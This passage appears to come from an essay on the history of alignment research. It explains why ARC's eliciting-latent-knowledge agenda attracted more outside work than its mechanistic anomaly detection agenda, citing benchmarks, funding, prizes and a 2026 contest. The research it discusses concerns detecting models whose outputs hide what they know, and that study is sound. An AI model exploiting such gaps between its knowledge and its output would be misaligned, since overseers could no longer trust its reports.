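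Ease of testing probably influenced which problem researchers took up more than the difficulty of the mathematics did. Machine-learning researchers cope with difficult mathematics when they can see what it is for, and Fischer's group had independently developed a method close to ARC's for following cumulants through a network. ARC provided no benchmark for either problem, but outsiders could make one for latent knowledge from any set of questions with known answers. Explanations can't be checked against known answers in this way, and until 2025, when ARC began to compare its estimates with random sampling, outsiders had no agreed way to tell whether an explanation of a network was good enough.

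ARC's silence between late 2022 and June 2024 is a weaker explanation on its own. ARC also published little on latent knowledge in that period, yet the critique from Google DeepMind, the quirky models and Redwood's benchmark all appeared in 2023. The silence may have done more harm to the newer agenda, because the 2021 report stated its problem completely, while the 2022 paper left important terms undefined and outsiders needed to know which definitions ARC still believed in.

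Latent knowledge also had a year's head start and $274,000 in prizes. Open Philanthropy, which funded ARC, helped by supporting Burns through a fellowship and paying for some of EleutherAI's work on quirky models and anomaly detection.

Another advantage of the latent knowledge problem is that a simpler version of it is still useful. Researchers who drop the worst case can still ask whether a model's activations are a more accurate guide to the truth than its output. Mechanistic anomaly detection, by contrast, becomes outlier detection, an existing field, if they drop the explanation. This difference helped work on latent knowledge to spread, but it also meant that much of that work avoided the worst case, which is the hardest part of the problem.

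The 2026 contest partly tests these explanations. It required as much mathematics as ARC's earlier work on estimation, but entries received a numerical score, and 311 entrants took part in the first phase. Prize money and AI assistants no doubt attracted many of them. Even so, the turnout suggests that difficult mathematics had not been the main thing keeping people away.
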